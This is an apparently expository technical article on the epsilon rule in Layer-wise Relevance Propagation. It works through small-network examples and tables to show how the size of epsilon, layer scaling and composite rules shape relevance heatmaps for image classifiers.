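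When a neuron's pre-activation rises past zero, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the modified slope rises gradually from 0. The table shows this transition as the neuron's second contribution changes, with c_k = 1 and an epsilon of 0.1.

| Contributions | z_k | ReLU slope | First message under LRP-0 | Modified slope | First message under LRP-epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −5.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
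| 5 and −4.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 5 and −4.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 and −4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.91 | 4.5 |

Changing the second contribution by 0.02 raises the first message from 0 to 5 under LRP-0, but only to 0.45 under LRP-epsilon. So in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, the instability appears as sudden jumps of limited size, and the stabilizer turns each jump into a gradual change.

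If a network consists only of ReLUs and dense or convolutional layers, its LRP-epsilon heatmap changes continuously with the input for any epsilon above zero. However, a tiny epsilon replaces the jumps that occur when epsilon is zero with changes that are almost as abrupt. Max-pooling brings some jumps back, because the relevance moves all at once when a different location becomes the maximum.

Ancona and colleagues used the modified gradient to shorten the code. They replaced the derivative of each activation function with its output divided by the sum of its input and epsilon, and used the software's ordinary gradient computation for everything else. For an active ReLU, this ratio is exactly z_k / (z_k + epsilon). The replacement needs a correction for tanh because their code leaves out the sign of the input.

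### Why gradient-times-input is noisy

The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path whose neurons are all active contributes the product of its weights, and the other paths contribute nothing. When the input changes, some neurons switch on or off, and the sum loses some paths and gains others. A deep network has a huge number of paths, and a single neuron lies on many of them.

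In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the consequences to explain why residual networks, which add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, are easier to train than plain ones. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and random, untrained weights. They then computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

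With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted slowly from one input to the next, as in a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise: its value at one input barely helped predict its value at the next. Such gradients are called shattered.

The main theorem gives the rate at which the correlation between the gradients for two inputs falls with depth. If each input activates half of the neurons in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common, then half of one input's active neurons in each layer are also active for the other input. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. The correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L for a neuron L layers below the output, which is about 0.001 at ten layers.

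In residual networks the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L for L layers, which is about 0.06 at ten layers. With batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer, it falls only as the inverse square root of the depth. A noisy gradient is therefore mainly a problem in deep networks without residual connections.

The theorem holds for fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. However, they found similar behavior in convolutional networks on real data. They were studying training, so applying their result to heatmaps is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because the derivative they plotted is the one gradient-times-input uses. Tests of how well trained networks' heatmaps locate objects give more direct evidence.

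This result also suggests why epsilon helps. A small change in the input usually moves a pre-activation only a little, so the neurons that switch on or off tend to have pre-activations near zero. The stabilizer reduces the slopes of these neurons most. If epsilon is much larger than their pre-activations, they contribute little just after they switch on, so neighboring inputs should get more similar heatmaps.

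The input factor can also add noise. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST digits with increasing amounts of random noise. On clean images, the LRP-0 map was crisp, partly because the background pixels are zero and so get no relevance. As noise made those pixels nonzero, the map deteriorated, while a map of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable. Depth can't explain the deterioration, since the network had only one hidden layer. The comparison was made by eye, but it shows that a clean background in an LRP-0 map may come more from the image than from the network.

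### Bounds on the relevance values

Large weights can also produce large relevance values. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) studied how widely the values can range under different methods. They were interested in averaging heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, such as copies with added noise. It takes more copies to guarantee a stable average when the possible range is wider.

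For the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1 + beta, a starting relevance of 1 and n layers, they prove that the range is at most

2^(n−1) · (1 + 2 · beta) · (1 + beta)^(n−1)

if beta is positive, and at most 1 if beta is zero. The weights don't appear, because the rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, which keeps each fraction between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. The corresponding bound for gradients contains the product of the weight norms, which measure the overall size of the weights in each layer.

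The gamma rule has a bound that doesn't involve weight norms only if gamma is large enough. For every neuron with positive contributions, the negative contributions must total less in magnitude than the positive total multiplied by the square root of gamma.

A bound that doesn't depend on the weights can still be loose. With beta = 1 and ten layers, the formula allows a range of 786,432, so it gives a useful guarantee mainly when beta is zero.

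Binder and colleagues give no theorem or formula for LRP-epsilon, although they write in their abstract that the constants for the alpha-beta rule are independent of weight norms, in contrast to gradient-based methods and LRP-epsilon. The supplement to a later version, which Binder and colleagues (2026) presented at the CVPR computer vision conference, gives proofs for the alpha-beta and gamma rules.

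A single neuron is enough to show the contrast between LRP-epsilon and the alpha-beta rule. Suppose an output neuron has two inputs of 1, with weights w and −w, and a starting relevance of 1. Its pre-activation is zero, so LRP-epsilon assigns w/epsilon to one input and −w/epsilon to the other. Doubling the weights doubles both values, so any bound for LRP-epsilon must depend on the weights. The alpha-beta rule assigns 1 + beta and −beta for any positive w. If the relevance starts from the logit, as it usually does, the alpha-beta values also depend on the weights, because the logit does.

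The alpha-beta rule doesn't reduce to gradient-times-input, although *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) derives both gradients and the whole alpha-beta family from a two-player game on the network. How much the difference matters in practice depends on the test. In one test, for each of 1,000 photographs, Binder and colleagues averaged heatmaps over up to 100 altered copies, did the same with a separate set of copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. They then took the median distance.

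In the supplement's results for the residual network ResNet-50 with 100 noisy copies, the distance for gradient-times-input was about 530 times that for the alpha-beta rule with beta = 0. Much of this difference came from the different scales of the maps, but the distance was still about 8 times as large after the averages were rescaled to equal length. The order isn't the same for every rule. When the copies had changed colors and brightness instead of added noise, the rescaled distance for gradient-times-input was 0.4 times that for the gamma rule with gamma = 1,000.

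ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so its gradient-times-input results also apply to uniform LRP-0. The 2025 paper's experiments include no LRP-epsilon maps, so they don't show how much a positive epsilon would narrow the gap.

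## Choosing the size of epsilon

Researchers have used values of epsilon from 10^−16 to 100. The effect of epsilon depends on its size relative to the pre-activations in the same layer, so a value that has no effect in one network can absorb nearly all the relevance in another. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what changes as epsilon grows and where the changes stop.

### A sweep through a small network

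The network has three inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons, one output neuron and no biases. Every input is 1, so each input's contribution to a hidden neuron equals the weight connecting them.

| Hidden neuron | Weights from inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Pre-activation | Weight to the output | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Contradictory | 0, 5, −4.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Weak | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

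The score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The output neuron uses LRP-0, so the hidden neurons receive relevances of 4, 1 and 1. Only the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs uses epsilon, which gives

R_1 = 12 / (4 + epsilon)

R_2 = 4 / (4 + epsilon) + 5 / (0.1 + epsilon)

R_3 = −4.8 / (0.1 + epsilon)

The −4.8 is the sum of −4.9 from the contradictory neuron and 0.1 from the weak one. The last column of the next table shows each map divided by its largest absolute value, the same scaling Bach and colleagues apply before they color a heatmap.

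| Epsilon | R_1 | R_2 | R_3 | Total | Scaled map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 51 | −48 | 6 | 0.06, 1, −0.94 |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 25.98 | −24 | 4.90 | 0.11, 1, −0.92 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.35 | −4.36 | 3.38 | 0.45, 1, −0.82 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.48 | 1.16 | 1, 0.91, −0.55 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.088 | −0.048 | 0.156 | 1, 0.77, −0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0090 | −0.0048 | 0.0161 | 1, 0.75, −0.40 |

An epsilon of 0.1 equals the contradictory neuron's pre-activation, so it halves that neuron's messages. But the scaled map looks almost the same as it does at zero, because those messages make up nearly all of both R_2 and R_3, and the two shrink together. Most of the visible change occurs as epsilon rises from 0.1 to 10.

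Input 1 overtakes input 2 in relevance when epsilon exceeds 6.4, the value at which 12 / (4 + epsilon) equals 4 / (4 + epsilon) + 5 / (0.1 + epsilon). This is larger than any pre-activation in the layer and 64 times that of the contradictory neuron. At this value, the strong neuron loses 62% of its relevance, and only about a quarter of the score reaches the inputs. In this network, epsilon can't suppress the contradictory neuron without also absorbing much of the other relevance.

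One way to check whether the map at 10 is better than the map at zero is to set each input to zero in turn and run the network again. Without input 1 the score falls from 6 to 3, and without input 2 it falls to 4. Without input 3 it rises to 54, because input 3 no longer suppresses the contradictory neuron. The LRP-0 map gets input 3 exactly right, with −48 for a rise of 48, but badly overstates input 2, with 51 for a drop of 2. The map at 10 puts inputs 1 and 2 in the right order, but makes input 3 look like the least important of the three. Setting epsilon to 10 hides the largest single effect in the network along with the exaggerated relevance of input 2, because both came through the same neuron.

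### The map at very large epsilon

The last rows of the table suggest that the scaled map settles. All the denominators are then close to epsilon, which leaves

R_j ≈ (1 / epsilon) · Σ_k z_jk · R_k

Scaling the map removes the factor 1 / epsilon. For the three inputs, the remaining sum is

3 · 4 = 12

1 · 4 + 5 · 1 = 9

−4.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = −4.8

So the map approaches the proportions 12 : 9 : −4.8, or 1, 0.75 and −0.40 after scaling.

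The limiting map is the LRP-0 map with every message weighted by the pre-activation of the neuron that sends it. Here the strong neuron gains at most a factor of 40 over the other two, which is the ratio of their pre-activations (4 to 0.1). In the limit, the contradictory neuron still accounts for more than half of R_2, and the relevance of input 3 stays negative.

The value of epsilon at which the map settles depends on the size of the largest pre-activation. If epsilon is ten times that size, all the denominators lie between epsilon and 1.1 times epsilon, and the relative weights of the neurons are within about 10% of their limits. In the example, this happens when epsilon is 40.

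When a deeper network uses a very large epsilon in many layers, each path from the output to an input is weighted in proportion to the product of the pre-activations along it. If every pre-activation on one path is twice the corresponding one on another, the first path gains a factor of 2 in each such layer, or 1,024 over ten layers. The limiting map can therefore differ from the LRP-0 map far more than in the small example, but a larger epsilon cannot take the map past that limit. Suppressing contradictory neurons further requires using epsilon in more layers or changing the rule.

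### Two settings on photographs

Bach and colleagues compared maps made with epsilon at 0.01 and at 100, using a pretrained network from the software package Caffe that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. The maps at 0.01 had finer detail and more negative relevance than those at 100, and maps made with other pairs of small and large values differed in the same way.

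In their explanation, a large epsilon would remove more negative relevance than positive because the pass-through factor shrinks the messages of neurons with small pre-activations most, and these neurons may send most of the negative messages. A neuron's pre-activation is small when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and then either the positive or the negative contributors receive large negative messages, whatever the sign of the neuron's relevance. Neurons with large pre-activations should mostly have positive relevance when the class score is positive, because the relevances in the layer add up to that score, and they should send mostly positive messages too.

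They attribute the loss of detail to the loss of negative relevance. Alternating red and blue pixels look like fine structure, and removing most of the blue leaves a broader red area.

The small network behaves as they describe. The negative relevance at the inputs is 89% of the positive relevance when epsilon is zero, 56% when it is 1, and 29% when it is 10. It approaches 23% as epsilon grows without bound.

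The effect of epsilon on the share of negative relevance depends on which neurons carry the negative evidence. Suppose a strong neuron has contributions of 9 and −5 and a relevance of 4, and a weak neuron has a single contribution of 0.1 and a relevance of 5. LRP-0 gives messages of 9, −5 and 5, so the negative relevance is 36% of the positive. With an epsilon of 1, the messages become 7.2, −4 and 0.45, and the negative share rises to 52%. The share rises because the epsilon rule removes most of the weak neuron's message, which is evidence for the class, but only a fifth of each of the strong neuron's messages. Bach and colleagues knew that their account rests on assumptions. They called it a qualitative argument and said they had checked it on a small number of images.

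The choice of epsilon matters most when a user is studying the blue areas of a map, for example to learn why a network nearly rejected the correct class. If a large epsilon leaves less blue, it may have removed cancelling terms or real evidence against the class.

### Sparse maps and coarse maps

A large epsilon is said to make relevance maps both sparser and coarser. In a sparse map, a few features hold most of the relevance. In a coarse map, neighboring features have similar relevance, so fine detail is missing. A map can have either property without the other, as shown by four possible maps of a row of six pixels, each with a total relevance of 6.

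| Relevances | Sparse | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| 5, −3, 5, −3, 5, −3 | no | no |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | yes |
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | yes | no |

A larger epsilon shifts relevance toward the inputs of neurons with large pre-activations. The relevance map becomes sparser if those neurons depend on only a few features and the other features reach the output mainly through neurons with small pre-activations. This could happen in a text classifier that relies on two or three words. If the neurons with large pre-activations each depend on many features, the relevance spreads out instead.

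Whether a large epsilon makes the relevance map coarser depends on what the neurons with small pre-activations respond to. Suppose one neuron subtracts each pixel from its neighbor, and another adds up all the pixels in the same patch. On a nearly uniform patch of wall, the subtracting neuron has a pre-activation near zero, and its messages alternate in sign. The adding neuron has a large pre-activation and sends similar messages to all the pixels. A large epsilon leaves mainly the adding neuron's messages, so the map becomes coarser. At a sharp edge, the subtracting neuron may have the larger pre-activation, in which case the fine detail remains.

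Sparseness can fall and then rise as epsilon grows. A common measure of sparseness is the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have relevance of the same size and approaches 1 when a single feature out of many has all the relevance. In the small network, the index falls from 0.31 at an epsilon of zero to 0.08 at an epsilon near 3, as the two exaggerated values come down to the level of R_1. It then rises to 0.19 as epsilon goes to infinity.

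There is some evidence that the epsilon rule gives sparser maps in a large image network. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to choose a separate epsilon between 0 and 1 for each layer of VGG-16. They report a sparseness of 0.72, compared with 0.49 for LRP-0. These scores call for caution because they don't fit the paper's formula for sparseness, which divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the square root of the sum of their squares. That formula can't give a value below 1, and it gives larger values for maps that are more spread out. The reported scores must come from some other measure, perhaps the Gini index.

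### Why a fixed epsilon depends on the scale of the layer

Multiplying all the incoming weights of a hidden ReLU neuron (including its bias) by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The neuron's activation becomes ten times as large, but the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. Trained networks can differ in this way for reasons unrelated to the task.

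In the small network, this change gives the contradictory neuron incoming weights of 0, 50 and −49, a pre-activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Its relevance is still 1. The LRP-0 map stays at 3, 51 and −48, as it must, because it equals gradient-times-input and so depends only on the function. With an epsilon of 1, however, the map changes:

| Network | R_1 | R_2 | R_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
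| Original | 2.4 | 5.35 | −4.36 |
| Contradictory neuron rescaled | 2.4 | 25.8 | −24.4 |

The limiting map also changes, from 12 : 9 : −4.8 to 12 : 54 : −48.9. In the rescaled network, no value of epsilon gives input 1 more relevance than input 2.

The reason is visible in a single fraction. If s is the factor that multiplies the incoming weights (and the bias, if there is one), then

s · z_jk / (s · z_k + epsilon) = z_jk / (z_k + epsilon / s)

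for a positive pre-activation. Scaling a neuron up by s has the same effect as dividing its epsilon by s. With s = 10 and an epsilon of 1, the contradictory neuron behaves as if its epsilon were 0.1, while the other two still have 1. A fixed epsilon therefore treats neurons as faint or strong partly by the units in which training happened to leave them.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) discuss the general problem as one of implementation invariance. An explanation method is implementation invariant if it always gives the same explanations for two networks that compute the same function. They write that LRP lacks this property because its messages follow the structure of the network. Their main remedy, which they call canonization, is to merge batch normalization layers into the neighboring layers without changing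 the function.

Canonization makes the structure uniform, but merging batch normalization into a convolution can also change the scale that epsilon has to match. Batch normalization subtracts a stored mean from each value, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Suppose a convolution outputs 30, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 20, the weight is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1. The merged layer then has a pre-activation of 0.6. An epsilon of 0.1 would absorb 0.3% of the relevance at the original convolution and 14% at the merged layer. An epsilon tuned before merging may therefore be far too large afterward.

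### Making epsilon relative to the layer

Montavon's code ties epsilon to the scale of the layer by multiplying the root mean square of its pre-activations by a constant:

epsilon = r · √(mean of z_k²)

The constant r is 0.1 for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and 0.25 for the middle layers of VGG-16. The accompanying text describes the digit setting as 0.1 "std" (standard deviation), but the code computes the root mean square. The two are equal only if the pre-activations average zero. In the small network, the root mean square is 2.31 and the standard deviation is 1.84, so someone who follows the text would get an epsilon about a fifth smaller.

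With r = 0.25, epsilon in the small network is 0.58 and the relevance map is 2.62, 8.25 and −7.08. Input 1 would get more relevance than input 2 only at r = 2.8, about eleven times the VGG-16 setting.

A relative epsilon removes the effect of any rescaling that applies equally to the whole layer. If a layer's incoming weights and biases are all ten times as large and its outgoing weights a tenth as large, the root mean square and epsilon are also ten times as large, so every fraction stays the same. In a network without biases, the map also keeps its proportions when the whole input becomes brighter or fainter by a constant factor. With a fixed epsilon, a fainter copy of a photograph would lose more relevance.

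Setting epsilon to a fraction r of the root mean square pre-activation doesn't remove the effect of rescaling a single neuron. When the contradictory neuron is scaled up by 10, the root mean square rises only from 2.31 to 2.38, because the strong neuron dominates it. With r = 0.25 the map becomes 2.61, 32.2 and −30.6, nearly as lopsided as with a fixed epsilon. Removing this effect would require a separate epsilon for each neuron, for example one proportional to its typical pre-activation over many inputs. But a neuron that is always faint would then no longer count as faint. Any filter that compares neurons with each other depends on their relative scales.

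Scaling epsilon by the root mean square has some side effects. The root mean square includes inactive neurons, which have no relevance to pass on. Adding a fourth hidden neuron with a pre-activation of −8 to the small network would change neither the score nor the LRP-0 map, but it would raise the root mean square from 2.31 to 4.47 and nearly double epsilon. In a convolutional layer, the average runs over all positions in the image, so a strong pattern in one corner increases the filtering everywhere else. In Montavon's digit example, the average runs over a batch of twelve digits, so the map of a "3" depends slightly on which other digits are in the batch.

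### Values in use

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses the smallest epsilon, 10^−16, to avoid division by zero. Despite its name, the paper's "epsilon-stabilized rule" is closer to the alpha-beta rule with beta = 0 than to LRP-epsilon, because it counts only positive contributions. In the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning, adding 10^−16 to a number above about 2 × 10^−9 doesn't change it, so an epsilon this small affects only denominators that are practically zero.

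*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) uses no stabilizer on simple artificial tasks and a stabilizer of 0.001 for classifying the sentiment of sentences. For one variant of LRP that needed a larger value, the researchers tried seven values from 0.001 to 1 and kept the lowest that was numerically stable, which was 0.2. This criterion is clear, but it concerns only stability and doesn't show that 0.2 gives a better explanation than 0.3.

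In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) used two values of epsilon for the same network, which detects heart disorders in electrocardiograms. They set epsilon to 0.0000001 when they applied the epsilon rule by itself, and to 0.1, a million times as large, in the dense layers when they combined it with the alpha-beta rule.

In their August 2026 study, Higgs and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.1 in every layer and compared the attributions with gradient-times-input over 500 states of the chaotic system. The correlation was 0.95 with signs included and 0.90 for magnitudes alone, so even an epsilon they call relatively large left the attributions close to those at an epsilon of zero. The network's training data had a variance of 1 in each variable, and the same epsilon could have quite a different effect in a network with smaller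 pre-activations.

An epsilon of 0.1 can mean a fixed number, as in the geoscience and heart studies, or a tenth of the layer's root mean square, as in Montavon's code. In the small network, the fixed value gives R_2 = 26 and the relative one gives 16. *ECQx* notes that epsilon can suppress noise if it is large enough, which can't be judged from the number alone.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust epsilon and similar settings to each dataset as the main drawback of the modified LRP rules. Few researchers have searched systematically for good values. In *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bermúdez Schettino (2022) tested relative values from 0 to 1 in the middle layers of VGG-16 on 50 photographs of axolotls. When the most relevant regions were removed first, values of about 0.4 to 1 scored best. There was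 little visible difference between the maps, and no setting was best for every purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that their LRP-epsilon maps looked alike whichever measure of quality they optimized.

The test behind the axolotl scores is pixel-flipping, which removes or replaces pixels in order of relevance and records the class score after each step. If the most relevant pixels go first, a good map should make the score fall quickly. If the least relevant go first, the score should stay high for as long as possible. These two versions can favor different values of epsilon, as the small network shows when removal means setting an input to zero:

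| Order of removal | Scores with epsilon below 6.4 | Scores with epsilon above 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 1, 0 |
| Least relevant first | 6, 54, 51, 0 | 6, 54, 3, 0 |

A large epsilon does better when we remove the most relevant input first, because the score falls faster. If we remove the least relevant input first, a small epsilon does better, because the score stays at 51 instead of dropping to 3. The test also depends only on the ranking of the features, so it gives the same result for epsilons of 0.1 and 1 in this network, although R_2 differs by a factor of five.

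### A procedure for setting it

1. Decide whether epsilon only has to prevent division by zero or should also filter. In the first case, a millionth of the layer's typical pre-activation is a reasonable start. Multiply it by ten and make the map again. If the picture changes, the stabilizer is already filtering, or there are denominators so close to zero that the map is unstable.

2. For filtering, measure the root mean square of the pre-activations in each layer where epsilon will apply, after any merging of batch normalization. Set epsilon to a multiple of that number. When the aim is to compare maps of different images, compute the root mean square once over a sample of images and keep it fixed. This still corrects for the scale of the layer, and no map then depends on what else is in the batch.

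3. Make maps at several multiples, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 10, with all other settings unchanged. Scale the maps in the same way for viewing, but keep the unscaled totals as well. Once the scaled map has stopped changing, there is nothing to gain from a larger value.

4. Choose among the multiples by a criterion fixed in advance. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends defining a measure of heatmap quality, such as pixel-flipping, and selecting the rule in each layer by it. The same approach works for epsilon. The criterion should match the use of the map: removing the most relevant features first tests the evidence for a class, while a study of counterevidence needs a test of the negative features as well. Use different images for choosing the value and for reporting results. Without a suitable criterion, 0.1 or 0.25 times the root mean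 square is a sensible starting point, with a precedent in Montavon's code but no proof that it is the best choice.

5. Repeat the final map with a third of the chosen epsilon and with three times as much. If a feature that matters to the conclusion changes sign or falls far down the ranking, the conclusion depends on the setting, and readers need to see both maps. Publish the value together with the layers it applies to, and state whether it is a fixed number or a multiple of the root mean square.

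## Which layers to use the rule in

The epsilon rule is most useful near the output of a network, in the dense layers of an image classifier and, by some accounts, in the topmost convolutions. In lower layers, researchers usually switch to the gamma or alpha-beta rule, and they call the mixture a composite. The best measurements of composites support a top-layer rule that keeps negative contributions, but they don't show that a positive epsilon works better in those layers than LRP-0.

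### Where published recipes put epsilon

Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-epsilon for the dense layers and the topmost convolutions, and gamma or alpha-beta for the convolutions below. They would keep LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a different common practice, in which researchers use LRP-0 or an epsilon far below 1 in the dense layers, and the alpha-beta rule with alpha at 1 or 2 in the convolutions.

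Montavon's code for VGG-16 uses LRP-0 in the three dense layers, LRP-epsilon in layers 17 to 30, and LRP-gamma in the layers below. The numbering includes ReLU and pooling steps, so layers 17 to 30 contain the last six of the network's thirteen convolutions.

These recipes disagree less about the dense layers than they seem to. An epsilon far below 1 usually absorbs little relevance there, so the common practice and Montavon's code both come close to plain LRP-0. Samek and colleagues don't specify a size for epsilon, so their advice fits a tiny value as well as a large one. The main difference is in the upper convolutions, where Montavon filters relevance with epsilon and the common practice separates positive and negative contributions.

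### Why the top layers need negative contributions

One argument for using LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the top layers is that relevance passes through only a few dense layers, three in VGG-16, before it reaches the convolutions, so noise from shattered gradients has little chance to build up. The noise is severe over the whole network. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself.

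The other argument concerns what the neurons represent. Each of VGG-16's two hidden dense layers has 4,096 neurons for 1,000 classes, or about four per class. Most of these neurons probably respond to features of several classes, and the output layer separates the classes by adding some of the neurons' activations and subtracting others. A rule that ignores the subtraction loses some of the information that separates the classes.

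For example, an image has a cat region and a dog region, each with an input of 1. Hidden neuron A weights them by 3 and 2, and hidden neuron B by 2 and 3, so both have an activation of 5. The cat score is 3A − 2B and the dog score is 3B − 2A, so both scores are 5. The cat score doesn't depend on the dog region. Without that region, A falls to 3 and B to 2, and the cat score is still 9 − 4 = 5.

When LRP-0 explains "cat", A receives 15 and B receives −10. A passes 9 to the cat region and 6 to the dog region, and B passes −4 and −6, so the cat region ends up with 5 and the dog region with 0. The alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0 (alpha-1 for short) ignores B's negative contribution, so A receives all of the relevance and passes 3 to the cat region and 2 to the dog region.

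| Rule in the output layer | Map for "cat" (cat region, dog region) | Map for "dog" (cat region, dog region) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| LRP-epsilon, epsilon = 0.1 | 4.9, 0 | 0, 4.9 |
| Alpha-1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

The hidden neurons have only positive weights, so LRP-0 and alpha-1 treat them identically. The whole difference comes from the output layer.

Alpha-1 can't recover a distinction between classes once the layers above have lost it. Under this rule, the fractions a neuron passes on are never negative and sum to at most 1, so the sum of the absolute differences between two classes' relevances can't grow with each step down. In the example, the relevances of A and B differ by 10 in total under alpha-1 and by 50 under LRP-0. The step to the regions divides both by five, leaving 2 and 10. A composite can use alpha-1 in the lower layers because the signed rule at the top gives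 it a larger difference to start with.

*When Explanations Lie* criticizes methods that send back a custom relevance score instead of the gradient, such as deep Taylor decomposition, which passes on only positive relevance. Of the methods of this kind that it tested, only DeepLIFT passed.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared rules on a photograph of a dog and a cat. With alpha-1 throughout VGG-16, the maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlighted much the same areas. With LRP-epsilon in the dense layers, the maps separated the animals. This held even when every convolution and pooling layer used the flat rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. The flat rule ignores weights and activations, so the separation in that case must come from the dense layers.

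But keeping negative contributions isn't enough. The uniform LRP-0 maps for the two animals were also hard to tell apart, and they were noisy.

Alpha-1 also has a problem with negative logits at the output. Suppose an output neuron has contributions of 3 and −4, so its logit is −1. Alpha-1 assigns −1 to the first input and 0 to the second, so the only evidence for the class looks like evidence against it. LRP-0 assigns 3 and −4, and the epsilon rule with an epsilon of 0.1 assigns 2.7 and −3.6. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that such sign reversals can spread to the entire map.

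### In the output layer, epsilon only rescales the map

An explanation of a single class starts with relevance at one output neuron, c. Under LRP-epsilon, neuron j in the layer below receives

R_j = z_jc / (z_c + epsilon · sign(z_c)) · R_c = p_c · (z_jc / z_c) · R_c

where p_c is the pass-through factor of the output neuron. No other output neuron has any relevance to send, so this one message is all that j receives. The factor p_c is the same for every j, and the whole layer therefore has its LRP-0 relevance multiplied by one number.

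That number then carries through to the input. All the rules discussed here compute relevance in the lower layer as a weighted sum of relevance in the upper layer:

R_i = Σ_j m_ij · R_j

The weights m_ij depend on the activations, the network's weights and the rule's settings, but not on the relevance. Multiplying every R_j by p_c therefore multiplies every R_i by p_c, and the same holds in every lower layer.

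For the castle photograph, with its logit of 11.0, an epsilon of 0.1 in the output layer multiplies the map by 0.99, and an epsilon of 100 multiplies it by 0.10. After scaling for display, the two maps are identical. The size of epsilon can change the map's pattern only when the rule is used in layers below the output layer.

This matters most for networks with a single dense layer. ResNet-50's only dense layer is its output layer, so a user who follows the advice to use epsilon "in the dense layers" gets the same picture with any value of epsilon. The choice between LRP-epsilon and alpha-1 in that layer still affects the picture, because alpha-1 changes how relevance is divided among the layer's inputs.

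Montavon writes that the top layer of the digit network uses LRP-0 and the layer below uses LRP-epsilon. The code instead applies epsilon in the top layer and gamma in the one below, because its list of settings has one more entry than the loop uses. This mismatch doesn't change the pattern in each digit's map. But it does mean that the epsilon setting of 0.1 times the root mean square filters nothing in that network, so only the VGG-16 setting of 0.25 is a precedent for filtering.

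The result doesn't apply when comparing unscaled maps between images, since each image has its own logit and so its own factor. It also fails when the explanation starts from several outputs. For example, to explain why the network preferred "castle" to "church", someone might start with relevances of 11.0 and −9.5. With an epsilon of 10, the two factors are 0.52 and 0.49, which shifts the balance slightly toward "castle".

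### Why the lower layers use other rules

Samek and colleagues argue that it is hard to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel in a stack of many convolutions. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this.

Epsilon can't do the same job, because it shrinks all of a neuron's messages equally. The earlier contradictory neuron, with contributions of 5 and −4.8 and a relevance of 1, shows how the rules differ:

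| Rule | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 25 and −24 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon, epsilon = 0.2 | 12.5 and −12 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, gamma = 0.25 | 4.3 and −3.3 | 1 |
| Alpha-1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Gamma and alpha-1 reduce the messages much further without absorbing any relevance, but alpha-1 also removes all trace of the second input's negative effect. This loss is serious in the dense layers, where subtraction separates the classes. It matters less near the input, where the second contribution may just be the dark side of an edge.

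The upper convolutions lie between these cases. Their neurons respond to larger and more specific features than neurons near the input do, so negative contributions may still carry information about the class. But relevance has already passed through several layers, and many weakly activated neurons add small variations to the map. Epsilon can reduce the influence of those neurons while keeping the signs of the contributions.

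There is little direct evidence for filtering in these layers. Samek and colleagues say only that they have observed the rule to work well there. The closest thing to a measurement is Bermúdez Schettino's axolotl test, which favored fairly large values of epsilon.

The first layer needs separate treatment if its inputs can be negative, as rescaled pixels often are, because the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive inputs. Samek and colleagues recommend special rules for this layer, such as the z^B rule, which uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Montavon uses this rule in both networks.

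### A test on two photograph collections

Before 2019, support for composites came from looking at heatmaps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure the benefit by checking how much of the relevance falls on the object the network is supposed to recognize.

They used two image datasets in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. On Pascal VOC 2007, they explained CaffeNet's predictions for about 10,000 images. These images often show several classes, and they scored each class separately, which gave about 15,000 measurements. On ImageNet, they explained VGG-16's predictions for the 50,000 validation images, each of which has boxes for one class.

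The basic score is the share of all positive relevance that lies inside the box. Large boxes make a high share easy, so the researchers also computed a weighted score:

weighted score = share inside the box · (image area / box area)

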